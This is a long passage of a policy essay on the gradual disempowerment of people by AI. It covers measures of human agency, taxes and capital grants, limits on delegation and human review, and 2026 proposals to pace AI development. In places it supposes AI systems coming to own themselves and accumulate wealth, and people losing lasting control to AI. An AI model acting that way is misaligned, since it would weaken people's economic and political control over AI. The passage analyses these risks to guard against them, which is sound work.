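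One proposed measure for politics is the complexity of legislation, as a stand-in for whether people can understand it. Governments publish their laws, so anyone can count words, exceptions and cross-references, and old statutes provide a baseline from before AI. But tax codes were hard to understand long before AI, and a longer law can be clearer than a short one. A legislature could also give away much of its power in one simple sentence, such as "The agency shall set benefits using an automated system." A more direct test would be to give citizens a real decision about someone's benefits and ask them to find the grounds for an appeal, with and without an AI's help.

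Kulveit and colleagues also want to know how well traditional democratic mechanisms still influence outcomes. Gilens and Page measured something close to this when they compared public opinion with US policy from 1981 to 2002. Researchers could repeat that study every decade to see whether policy reflects voters' views even less than before.

### Present influence and permanent loss

All these indicators describe the present. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* scores people's present agency from 0 to 1, as *H*<sub>agency</sub>, and treats its permanent loss separately. Agency here means people's practical ability, through their institutions, to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI. People can have agency in this sense without supervising every action.

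For permanent loss, the paper uses a probability:

*Q*<sub>agency</sub> = *P*(no permanent loss of agency | *F*),

where *F* is a specified hazardous process, such as handing public administration to AI. The chance of permanent loss is then 1 − *Q*<sub>agency</sub>.

Two invented countries show why the distinction matters. In the first, AI makes most administrative decisions, so *H*<sub>agency</sub> is only 0.3. But the country keeps trained officials and its own records, and it can end its AI supplier's contract at a month's notice, so *Q*<sub>agency</sub> is 0.95. In the second, officials still make most decisions and *H*<sub>agency</sub> is 0.8, but the government has closed its training colleges and given the supplier the only copy of its records. If the second country's *Q*<sub>agency</sub> is 0.4, it has a 60% chance of permanent loss, compared with 5% in the first, yet a survey of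 present influence would wrongly rank it as the safer of the two.

Neither quantity is readily available for a real country. The paper offers no calibrated scale for *H*<sub>agency</sub> and leaves open whose influence counts and over which decisions, so a dictatorship and a democracy might both score well. *Q*<sub>agency</sub> is even harder to measure because it concerns the future. If people fail to recover influence for ten years, that doesn't prove they never will. For now, the two quantities are more useful for distinguishing two claims that people often confuse than for calculating anything.

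Other researchers have formulas that can produce actual numbers, at least for a single person or agent. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) judges them by four requirements:

- The measure shouldn't depend on assumptions about which goals a person is likely to have.
- It should reward steering and not luck.
- Its zero and its one should mean something.
- It should show how much a person has lost.

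One candidate measure, POWER, averages how well an agent could do across many possible goals. It fails the first two requirements. A person whom the state keeps comfortable whatever she does would score highly without influencing anything, so POWER would detect almost no relative disempowerment.

Another candidate, *empowerment*, measures how many different futures a person's actions can reliably bring about. Someone who can choose among eight wallpapers has log<sub>2</sub> 8 = 3 bits, while someone who can decide whether a factory opens next door has 1 bit. Empowerment measures a person's ability to steer the future, but it doesn't account for what she cares about, so it can't show how much she has lost by her own standards.

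Such formulas would be difficult to extend to a whole society. They need a list of possible actions and somebody who chooses among them, but *Reframing AI Loss of Control* points out that humanity has no defined seat of authority and no explicit objectives.

### Acting on a warning

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends estimating narrower probabilities, including the chance that people detect a hazard in time and the chance that they then intervene successfully. Multiplying the two gives the chance of stopping the hazard. Suppose a better indicator raises the chance of timely detection from 50% to 90%. If people who see the warning have an 80% chance of acting on it successfully, the chance of stopping the loss of influence rises from 40% to 72%. If they have a 10% chance, it rises from 5% to 9%, which is one eighth of the gain.

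People may also fail to act on a slow decline. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), a speculative paper set around 2049, imagines governments that keep sending emergency relief to collapsing industries but do nothing about people's shrinking part in the economy. America's labour share is a milder, real example. It has fallen by an average of about 0.4 points a year since 2000, and the government published the figures throughout.

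In its second year, the freight company could discover that its staff were losing the ability to reverse the agents' decisions, and it could still keep its clerks. But if it did, it would lose business to rivals that let theirs go, unless somebody with authority over the whole industry acted on the same warning. By the fifth year, the measurement would be just as accurate, but only three clerks would be left to take the work back.

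## Taxes, redistribution and ownership

By its fifth year of using agents, the freight company has cut its clerks from 30 to three. The other 27 have lost their wages, and much of that money now goes to the company's owners. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson argues that humanity as a whole would keep its economic influence even if nobody earned a wage, as long as AI systems owned nothing. Some people would still own companies, land and computers, and they could have AI invest the proceeds for them. All income would come from capital and belong to people.

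AI systems might come to own property, however. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that some could "effectively own themselves". Davidson doesn't see why competition would lead to this, because an owner can let her AI earn money without oversight and still keep the earnings. If AIs did earn wages, he expects developers to make so many copies that wages would fall to roughly the cost of the computing the AIs run on, leaving them almost nothing to save. If they still had money to spare, governments could tax it at more than 50% and give the revenue to people.

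One participant objected that, by this reasoning, no company could ever grow, since competition would hold its revenue down to its costs. In practice, some companies earn a little more than they spend and reinvest the difference. An AI that earned 1% more than its computing cost each day and reinvested the surplus would be about 38 times larger after a year. Davidson accepted that wages probably wouldn't fall all the way to the limit. Another objection was that machine income would be about as hard to tax as corporate income, because an AI could pass off its own consumption as a business expense.

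A law barring AIs from owning companies would address part of this problem. Davidson would want a person to ultimately own every company run by AI, unless there was strong evidence that the AI was deeply aligned. But the law wouldn't determine which people own the companies, so it wouldn't help the 27 clerks.

### How earlier owners lost their lead

Owners of capital have fallen behind during rapid technological change before. Millidge's *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* gives the example of Europe's landed aristocracy, which owned most of the capital and controlled politics when the Industrial Revolution began. The aristocrats should have been ideally placed to make the huge investments that factories and railways needed. Yet within one or two centuries they had minor influence at best, even in countries where the change was peaceful.

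Part of the reason is that the valuable kind of capital changed. A landlord could charge a tenant farmer nearly everything the land earned beyond the farmer's keep, perhaps £10 a year, because both knew what a field would yield. An industrialist might make £100 from a factory on the same field, but the landlord knew little about factories and had to compete with other landlords, so the rent stayed near £10. The industrialist kept about £90 and could invest it in another factory.

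Spreading their money across the whole economy might have saved the aristocrats, but Millidge thinks this is harder than it sounds, because most of the growth came from new firms that outsiders couldn't easily buy into. Index funds have the same weakness today, because they mostly hold established companies. According to Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century*, private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Poorer Americans are in an even worse position, since about half of their wealth is real estate, and Trammell notes that a cheap house in Kansas City isn't used to build or run AI.

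Millidge also argues that the original owners' share will shrink towards nothing unless they capture all of the new value. This is true in the very long run, but how fast it happens depends on how much they miss. If an economy doubles ten times and the original owners lose 1% of each gain on their capital to newcomers, who keep everything they make, the original owners still hold 95% of the economy at the end. If they lose 50% of each gain, they end up 58 times richer but hold less than 6% of the economy, which is a good description of relative disempowerment. Millidge suspects that established owners have historically captured less than half of new value, which would make the second case more realistic.

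But the aristocrats lost their lead to people who were working for themselves. A commenter on Millidge's essay pointed out that strong alignment would change this, as if aristocrats who owned a given percentage of the capital also had the same percentage of industrialists and workers devoted to making them richer. That is a good answer for anyone who owns capital and can use aligned AI as capable as rival AI. Another commenter noted that the heirs of the European nobility are still rich on average, and someone replied that people notice only the families that survived.

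Even owners who keep their capital may not control it. Shareholders know much less about a company than its managers do, and someone with small stakes in hundreds of companies has little reason to study any of them. Millidge thinks that ownership mostly lets investors prevent the worst abuses, and that AI managers would be even harder to follow than human ones. People could therefore lose practical control of the economy while still owning all of it. Truthful AI advisers would help, but the freight company's board already gets honest advice and still can't improve on the investment plan.

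### What it would cost to give the poorer half a fifth

So far, accumulating capital has tended to limit inequality. As owners buy more hammers, each hammer earns less because there are only so many workers to use them, and those workers earn more. Trammell argues that this stops once machines can do all the work, because capital can then be used without workers. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarises a related argument that inequality would stay at today's level, since everyone would have equally good AI investment advice and earn the same return. Trammell expects the gap to widen instead, because the rich save more and can buy into private firms.

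Even if the distribution of assets were frozen, half the population would have very little. *Share of Financial Assets Held by the Bottom 50%* (2026), from the Federal Reserve's FRED database, shows that the poorer half of American households held 2.2% of financial assets in the second quarter of 2026. If wages fell to zero and all assets earned the same return, those households would receive about 2.2% of income.

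A government could raise this with a flat tax on all income, paid back in equal amounts to everyone. If the poorer half owns a share *w* of capital and the tax rate is *t*, its share of income is

(1 − *t*)*w* + *t*/2.

The first part is what these households keep from their own capital, and the second is their half of the tax revenue. For them to receive 20% of income, the rate has to be

*t* = (0.2 − *w*) / (0.5 − *w*).

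The result is similar for each of the Fed's measures of wealth. FRED's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Bottom* (2026) gives the figure for company shares, and Beren's *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth* (2026) gives the figure for net worth.

| Measure of capital | Poorer half's share | Tax rate needed | Part of the poorer half's income that the state pays |
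|---|---|---|---|
| Company shares and mutual funds | 1.1% | 39% | 97% |
| All financial assets | 2.2% | 37% | 93% |
| Net worth, including homes and minus debts | 2.3% | 37% | 93% |

Share ownership is probably the best guide to who would own the AI, because companies would own most of it. The quarterly figures on share ownership are partly estimates, because the detailed household survey behind them takes place only every three years, according to the Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts Overview*.

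If the poorer half of households received a fifth of all income, they would still have only 40% of the average income per household. Fully equal incomes would need a tax of 100%. Even the tax needed to give the poorer half a fifth would come on top of the roughly 40% of output that governments in rich countries already spend, so total spending could approach 80% of output unless the new payment replaced existing pensions and benefits.

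Trammell thinks redistribution should become easier in one respect, because governments would no longer need to let people keep high earnings to encourage hard work. It would become harder in other respects. In an economy that grows by accumulating capital, a tax that discourages saving also slows growth. Owners can also invest elsewhere, and higher returns let them shift their capital faster. If an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries and one raises its tax, the investor can put all new investment into the other. At a 5% return, the other country would have twice as much of the investor's capital as the first after around a decade. At a 100% return, this would take less than a year.

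Land can't be moved, so taxing it avoids both problems, but natural resources earn only about 5% of the world's income. A tax on them would raise far less than the transfers in the table require. Trammell prefers a progressive tax on capital that many countries adopt together. Without such cooperation, people in countries that own little AI might receive nothing, since their governments would have few AI profits to tax.

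### Moving the burden from work to politics

The last column of the table matters more for influence than the tax rate does. The state would be paying nearly all of the poorer half's income at a time when, as Kulveit and colleagues warn, it depends on those people less than before. Redistribution would therefore make their income depend more on politics and less on the economy. A clerk would have to rely on her vote to protect her income as well as everything it already protects.

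Redistribution also does little to reduce the competitive pressure to replace people with AI. The freight company and its rivals can pay a tax on their profits and keep replacing clerks. A tax on computing might slow them, but only where AI and people cost nearly the same. Where mistakes are cheap to fix, the freight company pays $2.10 for an agent's quote and $15 for a clerk's. A 100% tax on the agent's running cost would add only 10 cents. The tax would have to be 129 times the running cost to make the agent's quote as expensive as the clerk's.

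The main proposals therefore have to be judged by what they give people and who can take it away.

| Instrument | Does it protect income? | Does it protect influence? | Who could revoke it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on AI or computing | Only if the state passes the money on | Slightly, where it slows delegation | The legislature; companies can also avoid it by moving |
| Universal basic income | Yes, while the state pays it | A little, through what people buy and donate | The legislature, in any budget |
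| Public wealth fund | Yes, if it pays a dividend | Only if citizens direct how it votes its shares | The legislature, or a government that controls the fund |
| Shares given to each person | Yes, until the person sells them | Yes, if people can use the votes | The state, by taxing or seizing them |
| Computing capacity given to each person | Yes, if people can rent it out | Possibly, because people can run AI of their own | The state or the data centre's operator |

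A public fund and individual shares could pay everyone the same amount and still distribute influence very differently. If a fund owns 20% of every AI company, whoever appoints its managers can control 20% of the votes at every shareholders' meeting, which would tempt a president to take over the appointments. If people own the same shares individually, nobody can control those votes without persuading many citizens, though most might let an AI vote for them or not vote at all.

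Trammell gives a similar reason for spreading capital and not just income. If the state collects and redistributes the income anyway, it might as well own everything, and private property would no longer serve its main purpose of keeping power dispersed. Trammell doubts that democracy must fail once labour loses its value, since people can also have power through their ability to disrupt. Physical fitness used to be a by-product of work, and people who want it now go to the gym. A society might likewise have to deliberately create the bargaining power that work used to provide. The comparison is reasonable, but people trying to gain bargaining power may need a rival's permission, which they don't need to exercise at a gym.

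A fixed amount of computing capacity would also soon become a small part of the total. If the world's supply doubled every year, an allotment that began as 20% of all computing would be only 0.6% after five years. People would need a right to a percentage of the total instead. They would also need some protection against the operator cutting them off, given how quickly Anthropic was able to do this to its customers in June 2026.

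### Alaska's yearly bargain

Alaska invests part of its oil revenue in the Alaska Permanent Fund, which Fortune (2025) valued at $83 billion, and has paid residents a dividend from the fund every year since 1982. The state constitution protects the fund's principal but not the dividend, which lawmakers set in the annual budget.

In April 2026, the finance committee of Alaska's House of Representatives added a dividend of roughly $3,800 to the budget. Senate leaders still wanted $1,000, according to KMXT's *Alaska Senate leaders still aiming for $1,000 dividend despite high oil prices* (2026). Five days later, KMXT's *Alaska House passes budget with $1,500 Permanent Fund dividend* (2026) reported that the full House had reduced the dividend to $1,500. The two chambers eventually agreed on $1,000 plus $200 of energy relief, according to the Miami Herald's *Alaska House approves operating budget,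 setting up final Senate vote*. The governor can reduce or remove a budget item but cannot increase it, according to Alaska Public Media's *Alaska Legislature finalizes $1,000 PFD* (2025).

Alaska's Permanent Fund dividend varies a good deal from year to year. In 2024 residents got $1,702, including energy relief, according to the Juneau Empire's *This year’s Permanent Fund Dividend is $1,702*. In 2025 they got $1,000, the least since 2020. A family that relied on the money had to plan around a 41% cut it had done nothing to cause.

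The dividend is also only part of what the fund provides. Alaska Public Media's *Alaska lawmakers settle on roughly $1,650 PFD, energy relief amount* (2024) puts that year's planned dividend, before energy relief, at about $1,360, or 25% of the legislature's annual draw on the fund. The draw was therefore worth about $5,440 per recipient, and lawmakers kept roughly $4,080 of that for the rest of the budget. Residents benefit from the services this pays for, and many may prefer them to cash, but the legislature makes that choice for everybody.

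Alaska's dividend suggests that a public payment can survive for decades, but its size is discouraging. It has also had favourable conditions, because Alaska's politicians answer to voters who notice when the cheque shrinks, and the state still needs those voters to staff its schools, ports and oil fields. For most residents the dividend supplements wages, so a bad year is an annoyance. But the poorer half in the tax calculation would get more than nine tenths of their income from a public payment.

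### Capital that people can't cash in

Davidson proposes a way to avoid permanent dependence on the state. The government would tax AI and give everyone some of the money, and the law would require people to invest it in the market and spend only the interest. Everyone would then have their own income, and the state wouldn't have to redistribute again each year.

Alaska's dividend needs a new decision every year, so nobody gets paid if lawmakers can't agree. Under Davidson's scheme people would still receive their interest, because the government would have to act to stop it. Seizing everyone's investments would also be far more noticeable than trimming a payment in a budget negotiation, so it would be easier to organise against. The ban on cashing in investments protects people from losing their capital through debt, fraud or one bad year. Such losses would concentrate ownership again.

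Under this scheme, however, people who spend all their interest would own a shrinking share of capital, because their capital stays the same while the economy grows. Suppose the poorer half starts with 20% of all capital and everyone earns a 10% return each year. The poorer half spends its whole return, and the richer half reinvests half of its own, so the richer half's capital grows 5% a year. After 30 years, the poorer half holds 5.5% of the total. It is no poorer than before, but it has lost nearly three quarters of its share, and the state would have to redistribute again to restore that share.

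Lawmakers could fix this by letting people spend only half of their return. The poorer half's capital would then grow as fast as everyone else's, keeping its share at 20%, but in the early years people would have only half as much to live on. Trammell suggests a similar rule, a maximum rate of spending, to stop people from running down assets that they and their heirs will always need. Trammell also considers a minimum rate of spending for the rich, so that the biggest savers' wealth can't outgrow everyone else's. Both rules would need a state that keeps enforcing them against its wealthiest citizens.

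Children are another reason the state would stay involved. A child born after the grants has no capital unless her parents pass some on, and a couple with four children would have to split theirs more ways than a couple with one. Trammell proposes taxing large inheritances and topping up small ones, perhaps starting with a bonus at birth. That would work, but the state would still be redistributing wealth, once in each lifetime instead of once a year.

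The government could also weaken the scheme without abolishing it, by raising the tax on returns or changing what counts as interest. For example, if a company pays no dividends and its share price doubles, an official has to decide how much of the gain its owners may spend. Davidson's proposal improves on Alaska's system by removing the yearly vote on whether people get an income, but people would still depend on courts and officials to respect their property, with no wages to fall back on.

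Whether the scheme protects influence depends on details that Davidson's short sketch leaves open. If people may move their money between companies and vote their own shares, they can withdraw support from a company that harms them. If the law puts everyone's money into one fund and lets its managers vote, people have an income but little say in how companies are run.

The initial grants would also have to be very large. FRED's *Net Worth Held by the Bottom 50%* (2026) puts the poorer half's wealth at $4.28 trillion, which implies total household wealth of about $186 trillion. Raising that half's share to 20% through a single flat levy on wealth, shared equally among everyone, would mean collecting about 37% of all household wealth, or $69 trillion. Davidson would fund the grants from AI taxes instead, which could spread the cost over many years. But until the last grant arrived, people would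 depend on successive government budgets to fund the rest, while fewer and fewer of them had jobs and could strike.

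## Limits on delegation and slower AI development

Taxes and grants help the freight company's clerks only after AI agents have taken over their work. A government could instead require people to keep making some decisions, or try to slow the development of AI that can make those decisions.

### Requiring a person in the decision

The EU already has rules that limit delegation. Since 2018, its data protection law has given people a right, with some exceptions, not to face a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. A company could try to get around this by having an employee sign whatever the software recommends. The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the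 score.

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of uses it classes as high-risk, such as hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. Developers must design each system so that its overseers can understand its limits, stay aware of their own tendency to trust it too much, disregard its output and stop it. Organisations that use these systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. But the Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, where two people usually have to confirm a match separately.

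Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. Even then, the freight company could let its agents set prices and draft investment plans, because neither use is on the high-risk list. The Act mainly protects people affected by decisions, such as job applicants and borrowers, and does much less for the people who used to make those decisions.

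### Whether reviewers can do the job

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms in government. He found little evidence that people can do what these policies expect of them. They often defer to an algorithm's bad advice, and they also override its good advice. Green concluded that the policies create a false sense of security, which lets agencies adopt flawed software and blame front-line staff when it fails. He wanted agencies to show, before adopting an algorithm, that it suits the task and that their form of oversight works.

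Later experiments mostly support him. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%, so expertise helped but didn't solve the problem.

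Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. Where the AI was better than people, adding a person tended to make the results worse. If that still holds, rules requiring human approval will reduce accuracy more as AI improves, and companies will have good evidence for asking governments to drop them.

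These experiments predate today's agents, and they measure accuracy rather than influence. A reviewer who slightly lowers the average quality of decisions may still be worth having for the one occasion when she refuses, as Petrov did. But she has to be paying attention, which is difficult with so many decisions to review.

Suppose a company's AI makes 10,000 decisions a day and a person needs two minutes to check each one. Checking them all takes about 333 hours, so the company needs 42 people who do nothing else for eight hours a day. If it employs only five, they have about 14 seconds for each decision. Every decision will still carry a signature, and an inspector who looks at the records will see that the company has complied.

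The five reviewers could instead spend the full two minutes on 1,200 decisions, or 12% of the total. A rule could allow this if the company chose some of the 1,200 at random and the rest for their importance. Reviewers might still lose concentration, because if one decision in 1,000 is wrong, a reviewer who checks 240 a day finds an error about once every four days. Airports have the same problem with X-ray screeners, and partly address it by inserting fake images of weapons into the scans. A regulator could similarly plant bad decisions and publish how many each company's reviewers caught.

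Even a properly enforced approval rule preserves much less human work than it might seem to. The freight company once employed 30 clerks to write 900 quotes a day. Four reviewers could check all 900 at two minutes per quote. After a few years, the reviewers might no longer know how to write a quote themselves, even though they would still have the right to reject one.

### When only some countries adopt the rule

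A limit on delegation can do more to slow displacement if it changes how fast firms grow. In the selection model, delegating firms start with 10% of output, grow 15% a year to the others' 5%, and match the others' output after about 24 years. If a rule or a tax cuts the delegating firms' growth to 8%, catching up takes ln 9 / ln(1.08/1.05), or about 78 years. Delegating firms still grow faster and eventually overtake the others, but people have about 50 more years to find a better measure.

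This result assumes that the rule applies to every delegating firm. If some of them are in countries without it, those firms keep growing 15% a year. With a fraction *c* of the delegating firms' initial output covered by the rule, the two groups become equal when

90 × 1.05<sup>*t*</sup> = 10*c* × 1.08<sup>*t*</sup> + 10(1 − *c*) × 1.15<sup>*t*</sup>.

| Share of delegating firms' output that the rule covers at the start | Years until the groups are equal |
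|---|---|
| None | 24 |
| Half | 30 |
| 90% | 45 |
| All | 78 |

A rule that covers half of the delegating firms therefore gains six years, while one that covers all of them gains 54. The difference is so large because the firms outside the rule soon outgrow those inside it. If the two halves start with equal output, the firms outside produce more than six times as much as those inside after 30 years. A government that had adopted the rule would see its industry moving abroad long before then, and would come under pressure to repeal it.

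The government could reduce this leakage by applying the rule to imports. The EU's AI Act does something similar by covering companies outside the EU if people use their systems' output inside it. A government with a large market can set conditions for foreign sellers that one with a small market can't. But import rules don't help exporters, who have to compete with unrestricted firms in other countries' markets.

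States also have their own reasons to delegate. Kulveit and colleagues expect countries that rely on people for defence, economic development or regulation to fall behind countries that give AI more power. They add that rulers may value AI officials they can control, because such officials don't build independent power bases or object on grounds of conscience. A government that wants AI for this reason would have little interest in a treaty requiring human officials.

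Checking compliance with such a treaty would be difficult. Fujimoto and Benz describe a Cold War treaty that banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked identical from the outside. Inspectors told the two missiles apart by measuring the neutrons each gave off. Fujimoto and Benz point out that no comparable physical test can reveal a harmful AI system in advance. A limit on delegation would be even harder to verify, because a foreign inspector would have to find out whether officials thought about the decisions they signed.

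### The 2026 proposals

Most proposals to slow AI in 2026 were aimed at *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI builds better AI, which builds still better AI. In July, employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,386 signatories, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They say competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

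The letter's signatories ask for the ability to slow AI development, but they don't ask anyone to slow down yet. The tools they request would apply to AI research, so customers could still delegate as much as they liked to existing models. A slowdown could still help indirectly. Edward Hughes, one of the signatories, commented that slower progress towards automated research would give people time to understand changes across society.

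In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for companies to improve their models more slowly. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed in November with an outline for legislation. It supports compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators with roughly the same access as employees. It also proposes a waiting period, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company couldn't use a much more capable new model to improve its future models. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day version.

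The waiting period restricts only one use of a new model, so a developer could still sell the model to the freight company on the first day. But it could slow displacement by delaying later models that can do more of people's work. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

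| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay until superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

Gould and Bostock explain that the delays don't add up to more than this, even though the wait applies again to each new generation of models, because researchers can carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. They note that Amodei's proposals wouldn't provide the extra year or two he had hoped for. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) criticizes the 14-day promise more harshly, comparing Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon. The AI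 Futures Project's figures are uncertain medians that assume companies apply the wait throughout a rapid takeoff, but they would have to be several times too low for the delay to last years.

Another version would limit more of what a developer delegates to its own models. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposes that a company file a digital fingerprint of each new model with an auditor. For a set number of days after that, starting at 10 and possibly rising to 90, the company could use the model internally only for safety testing. The delay would briefly keep a new model out of the company's sales and legal work as well as its research, but it wouldn't affect how other businesses use models already on the market.

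Anthropic has also delayed training a model, as Lotz (2026) reported on 30 November in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. In a passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei says the company moved its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, from November to January. He says the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft, and that no incident prompted the decision.

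The AI Futures Project estimates that this delay of at least six weeks postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the figure is slightly higher. Anthropic's research continues in the meantime, so it can start the later training run with better methods. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both assessments could be right, since Anthropic may give up much of its lead over its competitors while hardly changing when somebody develops the dangerous capabilities.

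Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. The pause slows deployment only of Anthropic's newest models. Customers can keep delegating to its existing models in the meantime, and competitors can sell their own newest models to the same customers.

### A ban in Congress and a compact for the G20

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would go much further and ban anyone from developing or deploying AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. It would also ban AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Other advanced AI development would stop until a new federal agency had set rules for it. People who broke the law could get up to 20 years in prison.

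*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) adds that the bill would require federal approval before advanced systems are deployed. This would directly limit what AI the whole economy can use. Amodei's outline could do this too, since he wants the government to be able to block the release of models that pose an unacceptable risk to the public (quoted in Lifland). Under his outline, though, officials would judge each model separately, while the bill would permanently ban everything above a set level of ability. The bill's first definition of superintelligence depends on capability, not on an AI's goals, so it would ban even an obedient system that could replace people at almost any office job. But below that limit, firms could delegate as before, including to agents like the freight company's, which need to be good only at running a freight company.

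The bill might have a larger effect than its summary suggests. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that it also bans systems with any of six "precursor" traits, including the capacity to automate AI research, which the sponsors have said today's models can do. If courts agreed, businesses would lose frontier models they already use, and customers would lose some of the fallbacks they relied on in June 2026.

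Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, opposes the bill because it is permanent and applies to only one country. He is open to a temporary pause, perhaps lasting several years (Marcus, 2026, *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). The bill directs the US government to seek international agreements, but the American ban would not depend on them. Cappelletti gave the bill little chance of passing in the Republican-controlled Congress of September 2026. Casar has since said that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement should be a priority for the next Congress and might attract Republican votes. A narrower law would be easier to pass, but it would bring the debate back to AI research and would not restrict ordinary delegation.

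Britain hopes to reach an international agreement through its presidency of the G20 in 2027. The British Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), lists four guardrails for a proposed "Manchester Compact":

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
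- AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

None of these limits how fast AI is built or used. They resemble what Fujimoto and Benz call confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation instead of agreed limits. Countries may accept such measures more easily, and could later use them as a basis for limits. But the freight company already meets the first guardrail, since its agents do what the managers want and the managers can step in. Prime Minister Andy Burnham's broader principle, that people must always keep control of AI, could justify limits on delegation if the negotiators decided that people must be able to use that control in practice.

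### What a delay is worth

In the selection model, delaying the start would help people less than slowing growth. If better AI arrived five months later, the two groups of firms would become equal five months later, because their growth rates would not change. A pause of many years, which the AI Futures Project would like to see, would have a larger effect by limiting the tasks AI can do. Firms would still hand over tasks that existing models can perform. Companies such as Armstrong and Shah's insurer have put few of their ideas into operation, so a good deal more delegation is probably still to come even without any new model.

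Most of these proposals are meant to give researchers time to make AI safe, so they do little about displacement. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but not their economic and social effects. Improving alignment wouldn't deal with those effects. Governments would have to use the same time to pass rules on delegation, build up public ownership or train reviewers.

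Limiting deployment directly is probably harder than pausing development. A pause has to bind a small number of companies that need enormous data centres, which are difficult to hide, while a limit on delegation has to bind every freight company, hospital and ministry, and each of them could gain by evading it. A firm might pay people to approve decisions they don't understand and replace anyone who slows things down. If countries can't agree to pause development, they are unlikely to agree on limits on delegation.

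However, governments do enforce some rules on millions of employers. Minimum wages work partly because underpaid workers know what they earn and can complain. Approval rules might work the same way when a decision directly affects someone. A rejected loan applicant could demand that the reviewer explain the decision, and a reviewer who had spent 14 seconds on it would struggle to answer. But nobody outside the freight company has a similar reason to ask who really wrote its investment plan.

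Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI mostly to delay the loss of human influence, and even the 78-year result fits that description. Critics object that people would give up a lot for this delay. If a rule cuts a firm's growth from 15% to 8%, the firm produces only a little over half as much after ten years as it would have otherwise. The lost output might include medicines. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later, and argues that not building AI would deprive people of such benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers. He supports slowing down but considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

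The objection is strongest against measures that hold back all advanced AI, including systems that could speed up medical research. It is weaker against a rule that covers only certain decisions. A country could require a person to decide on dismissals, welfare claims and the use of force, and still let AI search for drugs around the clock. This would protect people's influence where losing it could hurt them most, and it would slow growth much less than holding back all advanced AI. But it would leave most competition between firms unchanged.

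## AI advisers, AI representatives and collective decisions

A rule that covers only dismissals, welfare claims and the use of force would leave the freight company free to delegate its prices and investment plans. Its managers might still voluntarily stop delegating these decisions if an AI they trusted told them that this was leading to a loss of human influence. Several critics of the 2025 argument about gradual disempowerment think leaders would ask AI advisers about the risk, get truthful answers and change course.

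### Asking an AI where events are heading

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson assumes that developers have solved alignment and can build truthful assistants that forecast better than any person. The heads of the leading countries and AI companies would want such assistants, which would warn them if they were about to lose power. Only a few dozen people would then have to agree on a limit, and each would have a reason to keep the agreement because they would deal with one another repeatedly. Davidson also thinks much of the work on gradual disempowerment can wait, because a slow danger is easier to study once it has begun and better AI will be available to help.

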